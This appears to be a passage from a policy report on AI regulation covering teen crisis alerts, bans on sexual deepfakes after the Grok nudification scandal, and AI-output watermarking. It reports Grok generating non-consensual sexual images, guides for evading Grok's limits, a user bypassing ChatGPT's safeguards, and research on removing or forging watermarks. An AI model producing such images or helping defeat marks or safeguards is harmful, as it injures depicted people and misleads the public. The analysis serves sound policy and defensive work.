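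From July 2027 companies must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. The reports won't include people who needed a referral but didn't get one. A high count could mean that a chatbot detects danger well, that it gives referrals to people who don't need them, or that it has many users.

Alerting a parent is the most drastic step. Under Adam's Law, a company that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm must alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a helpline. It must not alert the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger, as it might if the parent is causing the distress. When it alerts a parent, it must tell the child that it is doing so.

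Most alerts could still be mistaken. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and 100 of them are in imminent danger in a given week. A detector that catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would send 90 justified alerts and about 1,000 unjustified ones. Some parents would welcome even an unjustified alert, because a teenager who is not in imminent danger may still be unhappy. But a teenager whose song lyrics or history homework triggered an alert might well stop confiding in the chatbot or the parent. A company therefore needs a much higher threshold for alerting parents than for showing a crisis line's number, which means it will fail to alert parents to more of the real emergencies.

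### The Raine case and OpenAI's own results

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. His mother, Maria Raine, has since campaigned for legislation. Hoodline (2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates credit such personal testimony with helping New York's bill pass.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

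Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line many times and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had acknowledged that the company's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT might suggest a hotline at first but respond wrongly after many messages. A conversation like that would add 100 referrals to the total in California's annual reports.

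OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians and other experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the results of OpenAI's tests, which measure how often replies follow the company's own rules.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% |
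| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

The improvement is large, especially for psychosis, but 9% of the replies about suicide still broke the rules. OpenAI warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that its error rates don't represent average traffic, so the 9% can't be read as the share of all suicidal users whom ChatGPT failed. OpenAI also wrote the rules and the tests.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports over 95% reliability in long conversations. That figure and the 91% come from different sets of conversations, so the higher figure doesn't show that ChatGPT gets safer as conversations get longer.

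In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", notes that carry signs of risk from one conversation to another. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI found that safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. These figures are hard to use without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

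The summaries may also conflict with New York's new law. One of the features it bans is the use of information about a user's mental health from a previous session, with no exception for safety. A chatbot that remembered a fifteen-year-old's suicidal thoughts from Monday and responded more carefully on Tuesday would seem to break the law. California avoided this problem by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of memory. New York's attorney general could sensibly address the problem in a rule.

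### What independent testers found

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent before and after the August launch. The institute, which belongs to the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

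Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts with linked parents, and no parent received an alert. If the accounts were independent trials, 12 failures out of 12 would suggest that alerts reach parents in less than about 22% of such cases. But the accounts were all new, and the alerts may have failed for the same reason on each, so the result may not apply to a teenager who has used ChatGPT for a year.

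OpenAI promises alerts only in limited high-risk situations, and a high threshold would reduce false alarms. But the threshold seems too high if explicit statements about suicide on more than a dozen accounts don't reach it. A parent who has linked an account will reasonably assume that no alert means nothing is wrong.

Other protections worked. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role-play, which is easier to recognise than a teenager's state of mind.

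In October, Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, studied whether models refer users in mental health crises to help. Its DistressBench test covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that in about 35% of the test conversations, the models recognised the user's distress but didn't refer them to a resource such as a suicide hotline. The headline is misleading, because the 35% refers to conversations, not chatbots. The problem was worst in conversations with several turns, where the models tended to offer sympathy instead of a referral. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes the same pattern, apparently from the same research.

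These failures should be easier to fix than failures to recognise distress. Once the system recognises the danger, software outside the model can display a crisis line's number whatever the model writes. An app may already do this, and testing only its model would then make the product look worse than it is. Displaying the number could also satisfy the duty under California's law to refer users to crisis services.

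Cards don't always appear, though. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026) collects published tests. In one, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 58%, but even 58% would be poor for a crisis feature. In another test, none of 29 mental health chatbots fully met the standard for responding to a crisis. Moen writes for a company that has its own wellbeing app, so the selection of tests may not be neutral.

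### Privacy and access against protection

The privacy objection applies to both duties. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that to detect suicidal thoughts, a company has to analyse everyone's conversations and may have to keep sensitive information about their mental health. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI's safety summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some teenagers' records presumably contain mistakes about their state of mind. Age checks add faces and passports to the information that companies or their contractors hold, if only for a few days.

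Opponents also argue that the laws will cut minors off from useful products. The Business Council of New York State claimed in May that the state's bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity in a given week. That is good evidence that a ban would deprive them of something useful, although most homework help doesn't need flattery or simulated friendship. The Business Council's prediction is more plausible for small companies, which may find it easier to exclude minors than to build a second version.

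The best evidence for protection, which comes from the crisis tests and OpenAI's own admission about long conversations, supports better crisis responses much more strongly than age checks. The parents who received no alerts had linked accounts, so age prediction did not cause that failure. The missing referrals in Scale AI's test would have been just as serious for a 40-year-old user. A company can fix both problems without learning anybody's age, and the only burden on people who don't need help is usually a card they can ignore.

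Age checks make most sense for features that are lawful for adults and clearly unsuitable for children, such as erotica. Only adults who want such a feature then have to show a document. Georgia's law comes closest to this approach. California and New York instead restrict ordinary features, including memory in California and personal opinions in New York, for anyone whose age the company hasn't established. Many adults will therefore have to prove their age to keep those features.

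## Blocking sexual images of real people

"Nudification" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual image. Anyone can use a picture they find on a social network, and the person in it may never find out. The controls against this therefore protect someone who isn't using the product and can't change its settings.

### Duties not to generate and duties to remove

A ban on generating sexual images of real people applies before an image exists, so the maker of the AI system has to comply with it. A duty to remove such images falls on the platform that hosts them, and usually starts when somebody reports one. If a teenager makes an image in an app and shows it to classmates on a phone, the duty to remove it doesn't start.

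The EU's new ban covers generating realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Companies may not supply a system intended to produce either kind of material.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a two-part test for general-purpose tools, such as image editors. A provider breaks the ban only if both parts are true. First, the forbidden output must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". Second, the system must lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" that output and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

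"Reliably prevent" is a demanding standard. Recital 12 uses the softer "sufficiently reduce" but isn't binding, so courts may have to decide how often a safeguard can fail and still count as reliable. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

The European Parliament and Council also excluded realistic pictures of partly nude people from the "nudification" ban, as long as no intimate parts are visible and nothing sexually explicit is happening. The ban therefore doesn't cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, even if she finds it humiliating. Private users at home are not deployers, so national criminal law has to deal with them.

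American and British law put more weight on removal. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act doesn't prohibit a company from supplying the tool that made the image.

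Britain imposes both kinds of duty through several laws. Under the Online Safety Act, platforms must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds a 48-hour removal duty and new offences for tools that generate intimate images (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties*, 2026). Another law applies to the person who makes or requests the image.

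| Law | Who must comply | What it requires | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act ban | Companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally | Don't supply a system that foreseeably makes such images and lacks adequate safeguards; don't use one for that purpose | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms that host users' content | Remove a reported image within 48 hours | Removal duty applies since May 2026 |
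| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Anyone | Don't create or request a fake intimate image of an adult | Applies since 6 February 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Social platforms, with related duties for search services | Keep users from encountering the images, and remove them swiftly | Duties on illegal content apply since March 2025 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act | Platforms and search services; makers and suppliers of image generators | Remove reported images within 48 hours; don't make or supply generators | Enacted in April 2026, with some parts to start later |

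Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill* gives the start date of the British creation offence. The August 2026 copy of *Sexual offences and offenders*, the relevant part of the Crime and Policing Act, still marked the offence for generators of child abuse images as prospective. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, plans to consult by the end of the year on how its codes should reflect the 48-hour rule.

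Removal duties help only after someone has found the image. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They linked 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men to such material. Those counts include people whose names appeared only in leftover search results or on pages advertising a nudification app. Manipulated images were online for only eight members, all women.

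Shultz and colleagues also point out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal, and that most of the material is on small sites, often offshore. A 48-hour deadline would do little against a site that ignores the law. It would work better on a large platform, but an image there can reach many people within 48 hours.

### How Grok's restrictions changed

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available in its own app and website and inside Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit pictures with Grok, including pictures that other people had posted. Users asked Grok to undress the people in the pictures, and the results often appeared publicly under the original post. The victims included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

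Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that X first responded by warning its users. In early January, its safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The warning did not change the product itself. Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and minors on 7 January, according to Jaruszewski's *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026).

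On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images there and gave X payment details for those who did. But subscribers could still make them, and people who didn't pay could still edit pictures in the separate Grok app and on its website.

X announced two stronger measures on 14 January. It stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. It also blocked all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear through Grok on X in places where such pictures are illegal. The next day, Ofcom called the change to the Grok account "a welcome development" but continued the investigation it had opened on 12 January.

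Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, often warning it that the person shown had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a difference that could be due to chance in samples this small. Grok's public account was by then posting far fewer such images, so the restriction seems to have worked mainly on images that other people could see.

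*Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website. Some could have dated from before January, which would mean a failure to remove old images rather than to prevent new ones. But the article also reports that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly.

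The scandal probably influenced the EU's ban too, since the Council (which represents national governments) and the Parliament had both added the ban to their negotiating positions by March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced the most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted on X. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over eleven days from 29 December. About 65% of the sample were sexualised, and 101 images appeared to show sexualised children. The group therefore estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images in that period, and about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

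The estimate for children is based on those 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging age from a picture would widen that range. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This overstates the finding, because 23,000 is the middle of the range, and an image that appears to sexualise a child doesn't necessarily meet the legal definition of such material.

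The New York Times estimated more cautiously that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. It counted only women, which explains part of the difference. Neither estimate shows how many of the images depicted real people who had not consented, because researchers often can't tell from a finished image whether it was made from a real person's photograph. Both estimates also cover only images that Grok posted publicly, not those that users made privately in the app.

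### Investigations and lawsuits

Ofcom has not announced a decision almost eleven months after opening its case. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content by its October update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had also identified some pornography on X that was still accessible to accounts whose users had not proved they were adults, a problem unrelated to the reports about Grok. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom dropped that line of inquiry for now without making a finding.

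If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice and let X respond. It can eventually fine X £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom researchers also planned to test X and Grok in February and March with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, but the October update gives no results.

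Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction. The Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if its users can't interact with one another, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it doesn't generate pornography. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the law to such services, but they aren't covered until ministers use that power. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* notes that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has opened its own investigation.

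The European Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act in January and had not decided it by 3 December. The AI Act's ban doesn't cover the events of last winter because it didn't apply then. The Digital Services Act did apply, and Vergnolle argues that X had already failed to comply with it. None of X's three annual reports on the risks of its service assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

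Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. This reading is convincing because users could summon Grok by replying to a post. It also explains why Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce an existing duty. But that duty applies only to the largest platforms, while the ban also covers small nudification apps that would never appear in a risk report.

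Enforcement against those small apps may be slow in some countries. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Slow enforcement in those countries matters less for Grok, which the Commission's AI Office should supervise because xAI makes both the chatbot and its underlying model.

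According to Vergnolle, plaintiffs in the United States mainly allege that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". Vergnolle also cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing, according to Clubic.

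### What the available controls block

The simplest control is to refuse to edit any uploaded photograph that contains a person. This is very effective against the misuse of strangers' holiday pictures, and the software only has to detect that somebody is in the photograph. But it also stops people from brightening a wedding photograph, removing a passer-by or seeing how a jacket would look on them. It does not stop a user from requesting a sexual image of a celebrity by name, without uploading a picture.

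A narrower rule would refuse only edits that expose more of the person's body. This follows the AI Act closely. Under the Act, an edit isn't manipulation if it leaves the exposure of intimate parts and the nature of any sexual activity unchanged. The software would compare the picture before and after the edit, so a user could still adjust the contrast of a nude photograph, which a filter that checks only the result would block. But the rule would also stop an adult from undressing a picture of themselves, and a surgeon from showing a consenting patient the likely result of a breast reconstruction.

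X's rule of 14 January also covers bikinis, which for adults goes further than the EU ban requires. A swimwear shop could no longer use the Grok account to show its own consenting model in next season's bikini. That seems a minor loss given what users had been doing with the feature, and the shop can use a specialised tool instead.

#### Detecting nudity and apparent age

A nudity classifier scores the finished image before the user sees it. It works on uploaded photographs and on pictures made from text alone, but it can't determine whether the person is real or has consented. It may also flag medical diagrams, life drawings and photographs of breastfeeding as violations. The ban exempts nude pictures of people who don't exist and artistic nudes that aren't realistic, so a company that blocks all nudity also blocks many lawful images.

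The share of a filter's blocks that are mistakes depends on what users are asking for. Suppose xAI had run a classifier on Grok's output during the eleven days that the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied, and that the classifier caught 95% of sexualised images and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. It would have blocked about 2.85 million sexualised images and 81,000 others, so 97% of its blocks would have been correct. In the nerve-agent example, nearly all blocks were mistakes. Some of the sexualised images would have been lawful, but xAI could hardly have argued that a filter would mostly have blocked innocent images.

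Apparent age is harder to screen for. If a second classifier looked for sexualised children with the same error rates, it would have blocked about 22,000 such images and 230,000 others, so only 9% of its blocks would have been correct. As with age checks on users, many of the mistakes would involve young-looking adults. A company can avoid most of these mistakes by using the age score only on images that the nudity classifier has already marked as sexual. It can then set a very low threshold for deciding that someone looks like a child, because a mistake would only mean that an adult doesn't get a sexual image, and a family's beach photographs would still go through. This works only if the nudity classifier counts sexualised poses as well as bare skin.

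#### Checking consent

Classifiers cannot detect whether a person has consented, so a company has to collect consent. Under the Omnibus, companies whose tools are meant for making intimate images must distribute them in a way that allows the depicted person's consent to be reliably collected and proven.

A ticked box marked "I have permission" wouldn't be enough, because it comes from the person who uploaded the photograph. A better check would have the person in the photograph take a live selfie. The company would compare the two faces, describe the requested image to that person and record whether they agree to it. Consent has to be specific, so agreeing to one image wouldn't cover the next.

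This check lets through lawful uses that a nudity filter would block, but it creates a sensitive record linking a person's face to a request for a nude image. It also shuts out people who would consent but don't want to be scanned, and anyone who can't respond. The Omnibus allows for doctors who need such an image to diagnose or treat a patient who can't consent, for example in an emergency. The developer of a general image editor has little reason to build any of this. They can assume that a person in an uploaded photograph is real and hasn't consented, and leave intimate images to specialised products.

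#### Matching known images

Hash matching converts an image into a digital fingerprint, or "hash", and compares it with the fingerprints of known abusive images. With StopNCII, a service that Ofcom recommends, people can create the fingerprint on their own device and share it with platforms without handing over the image. Ofcom expected platforms to have hash matching in place by 30 September 2026, or to prove that they use something equally effective.

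Hash matching blocks very little lawful material, because it checks for particular images in a database instead of classifying what a picture shows. Mistakes occur mainly when a lawful picture gets into the database. But a newly generated image has no hash in the database, so the method can't stop an AI system from making one. It can stop people from uploading a known abuse image for editing, or a deepfake from spreading after the first report. It is therefore mostly a tool for meeting removal duties, and a company that relied on it to comply with the EU ban would fail.

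### Technique, coverage or the decision to release

Technical weaknesses explain some of Grok's failures. Even after X announced its limits, the chatbot complied with most of the Reuters prompts, and the guides that circulated in June suggest that later versions had gaps too. But the technology to do much better existed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined when Reuters gave them the same or nearly the same prompts. X also restricted its own public account within about three weeks of the feature's launch, which it could hardly have done if the problem had needed new research.

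The evidence of gaps in coverage is stronger. The January limits applied first to the Grok account on X, while people could get similar images from the same company's app. X's risk reports also covered the social network but left out the chatbot inside it, and Britain's law applied to X but not to xAI. The remedy, as with apps and developer interfaces, is to test each product separately.

Incomplete coverage doesn't explain why the feature launched in that state or stayed available while the images spread. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The company had already promoted a "spicy" mode for its video generator. When the abuse became public, X warned users and then charged for access before it restricted what the Grok account would do. It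 could have switched off editing of photographs of people on the first day, though this would also have blocked some lawful edits.

The main failure was therefore the decision to release the feature and keep it running. Vergnolle goes further, writing that Grok's guardrails were "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. That may be right, but it is a claim about motive, and the public evidence for it is mostly leaked documents and untested allegations. Ofcom and the Commission can demand internal records, so they are better placed to establish what xAI knew before the launch.

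Staff could have found the problem beforehand with very little work, by volunteering photographs of themselves and asking Grok to undress the people in them. If Grok had produced such images as often as it did in the first Reuters test, five attempts would have had a better than 99.9% chance of yielding at least one forbidden image. Testing for images of children is legally more delicate, but the Omnibus now states that its ban shouldn't prevent legitimate red teaming where national law provides a defence.

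## Marking AI-generated content

The duty to mark AI-generated content is easier to build into a product than a filter against sexual images, because the software can mark every output without judging it or refusing a request. Making the mark last after the content leaves the product is harder, because copying and editing can remove it and some people will try to remove it deliberately.

### What Article 50(2) requires

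Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible".

The European Commission (2026) explained four terms for describing marking methods in guidelines it approved in July. A method is effective if it lets people distinguish the system's output from other content, and reliable if it does so accurately when nobody has altered the content. It is robust if it still works after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks. Methods are interoperable if they work together across different companies' systems. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding.

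"Technically feasible" is an objective test, so a small company can't argue that a widely available method is beyond its own means. But no provider has to use a method that is still experimental. Cost can also be a factor where marking would achieve little. For example, signed metadata alone may be enough for a car's navigation system if its output can't leave the car.

A provider also has to make a detector available. According to the guidelines, a mark that nobody can check doesn't satisfy the law.

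The Act exempts standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter what the user supplied, and systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. The guidelines give examples of where standard editing ends.

| Needs a mark | Doesn't need a mark |
|---|---|
| A summary of a report | Corrected spelling and grammar |
| A rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning | A translation |
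| A photograph with a person removed, if this changes its meaning | A photograph with red-eye removed, or a black-and-white one turned to colour |
| Realistic speech in a particular person's voice | A transcript of a conversation |

The marking duty doesn't cover source code, single words, image captions or messages that only other machines read. A film studio has to mark the final output but not its working material.

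The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings that control how the model picks its words. A firm that sells a writing assistant built on one of these models could lose its marks by changing one of those settings and would still be responsible for the missing marks.

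### The code of practice and its signatories

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the four qualities into more specific measures. For images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, a provider that signs the code must normally attach digitally signed metadata to the file and put an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which the code requires when the text is longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words).

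Signatories must offer a free detector, although small providers may charge heavy users. Signatories may restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results are less reliable. They must test, before release and regularly afterwards, whether their marks survive compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning.

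The code calls for "low error rates" but doesn't set a maximum. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies will use their own. The provider therefore has to choose a pass mark and defend it, as it does for robustness under Article 15.

Detectors from different companies also have to work together by 2 February 2027. Otherwise, a reader checking a paragraph would have to try one company's detector after another, which would be tedious and make errors more likely. If 20 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, and their errors were independent, about 18% of human texts would be flagged by at least one. Companies can solve part of the problem by adding a public "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use.

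By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney, Adobe or Amazon. These companies still have to comply with Article 50, but they can't rely on the code to show that they do. National authorities will instead assess their methods individually, according to Commission guidance. A company that hasn't signed may still mark its output. Adobe, for example, helped found the coalition behind the main metadata standard.

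### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed a similar law, SB 942, in 2024. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | All sizes | Those with more than one million monthly users |
| Content covered | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video |
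| Hidden mark | Shows that AI generated or manipulated the content | Also gives the provider, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier |
| Visible label | A separate duty on deployers, for deepfakes and some published text | Providers must offer users the option of adding one |
| Detector | Required | Required, free of charge |

California and the EU differ more in how they treat content after it is generated. From 1 January 2027, the amended California law requires large online platforms to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data, let users see that data, and not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must include an option in new devices to record the origin of genuine photographs. The EU code only encourages platforms to preserve marks. California's approach makes more sense here, because a provider has no control over whether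 a social network deletes its labels, however good they are.

### Metadata, hidden signals and fingerprints

To add signed metadata to a picture, an image generator writes a short note labeling the picture as AI-generated. It then calculates a hash of the file's exact contents and signs the note and the hash with the company's private key. A checker recalculates the hash and verifies the signature against the company's public certificate. If somebody has altered the picture or the note, the check fails.

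The main standard for such notes is Content Credentials, also called C2PA after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. False alarms should be very rare, because forging a credential would normally require the company's key. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* offers a free checker that reads credentials without the file leaving the user's device. But the note is separate from the picture, so a screenshot of the flooded street is a new file with no note.

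A watermark puts the signal into the picture itself. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to change many pixels by amounts too small to see, and another to recognise the pattern. Engineers can train such a pair on cropped, compressed or recoloured pictures so that the pattern survives these changes. Audio watermarks change the sound in ways that listeners can't hear. The detector produces a score, and the company has to choose a threshold that balances misses against false positives, as with any classifier.

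The code requires both metadata and a watermark because they fail for different reasons. A screenshot removes the metadata but keeps most of the watermark's pixel pattern. But metadata can carry details, such as the time and the name of the system, that would be hard to fit into a robust watermark.

To fingerprint pictures, a company stores a compact description of each one it generates and checks suspicious pictures against that store, much as platforms do with known abuse images. The fingerprint isn't part of the picture, so this works even if somebody has removed every mark. For text, the company can keep a log of the output. But a database of everything users have generated is a serious privacy risk, and only the company can search it. Under the code, fingerprints and logs are optional, users have control over what the company keeps, and neither method is enough on its own.

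### How word choice can carry a mark

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

A model has written "The walk home was" and gives "long" and "slow" equal probability of coming next. The software draws two candidates at random according to the model's probabilities. It then uses a secret key and the few preceding tokens to score each candidate 0 or 1. It picks the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random. The higher score goes to "long" in some sentences and "slow" in others, so over many sentences each word still appears half the time.

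Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores of a finished text. In human writing, about half the tokens score 1 by chance. When the software chooses between two different candidates, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. Often both draws produce the same word, so the software has no choice to make. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, which has to be followed by "Mathematica".

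Suppose these effects average out so that 60% of the tokens in a watermarked text score 1, compared with 50% in other text. The table shows how many watermarked texts a detector would catch at two false positive rates.

| Length of text | Caught if at most 1 in 100 human texts is flagged | Caught if at most 1 in 10,000 is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 5% | 0.05% |
| 200 tokens | 69% | 17% |
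| 1,000 tokens | More than 99.9% | 99.5% |

With 20 tokens, a watermarked text has 12 ones on average and a human text has 10, a difference that chance easily produces. With 1,000 tokens, the averages are 600 and 500, and chance almost never produces a difference that large. These numbers are illustrative, because the real SynthID-Text runs many rounds of this contest for each token and gets more signal. Length has the same effect there, which explains why the code exempts very short text.

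The stricter column matters most to people who could be accused of using AI. A university that checked 10,000 human-written essays with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 100. The stricter threshold could reduce that to about one, but the university would then miss most short watermarked texts.

### How many generators mark their output

*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), the best survey of marking by image generators, predates the duty. It examined 50 widely used systems and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38%. The share has probably risen since August, because the largest companies have signed the code, but signatures are weaker evidence of marking than tests of the images would be.

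The large companies mark a great deal of content. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal et al., 2025) reports that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026), published by Google, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners on SynthID. Google has also watermarked Gemini's text output since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*.

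Partial adoption of marking limits what a reader can learn from a missing mark. Suppose half the pictures in a news feed come from AI and detectors can find marks in 60% of those. About 29% of the pictures without a detected mark would be AI-generated. According to Techyes, OpenAI's tool for checking images looks for both C2PA and SynthID and draws no firm conclusion if it finds neither. That caution is sensible, but readers who get used to seeing labels may start to treat unlabelled pictures as genuine.

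### What survives handling and attack

A mark has to keep working on devices and websites that the company doesn't control, whereas a content filter runs before the output leaves the company's servers.

Metadata is the easiest mark to lose, often by accident. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the causes. Social networks add to the problem. For the Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, Schaul (2025) posted an AI-generated video with Content Credentials on eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. California's rule for platforms addresses this failure.

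Pixel watermarks survive ordinary handling much better, but a determined person can often remove them. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked several published watermarks without access to their detectors, and even the most resistant type was then detected at most 43% of the time. The winning entry in a public contest to remove image watermarks (Shamshad et al., 2025) removed 95.7% of them with little visible damage. These results don't give a removal rate for every commercial watermark, but they make it hard to argue that any pixel watermark will stop a skilled forger. Pixel watermarks are more useful when people share a picture without trying to hide where it came from, as many do.

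Paraphrasing damages a text watermark out of proportion to the number of words changed, because each token's score depends on the few tokens before it, so a single replacement spoils several scores. If the key uses four preceding tokens, replacing one token in eight at random spoils about half the scores. In the simplified example, this would lower the share of ones from 60% to 55%, and the stricter detector would catch about 27% of 1,000-token texts instead of 99.5%. Han and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID-Text itself and found that paraphrasing and translating a text into another language and back made the watermark significantly harder to detect.

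Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it. It adds that a text with every word replaced is arguably no longer AI-generated. That argument is reasonable when a person rewrites the draft by hand, but less so when they have a second model rewrite it without adding a watermark.

Attackers can also add a mark to content that shouldn't have one. A politician who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could try to copy an AI watermark onto it. The code requires signatories to assess this threat as well as removal. Forging a mark may be more harmful than removing one, because people have more reason to trust a mark than the lack of one.

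### Quality, speed and privacy

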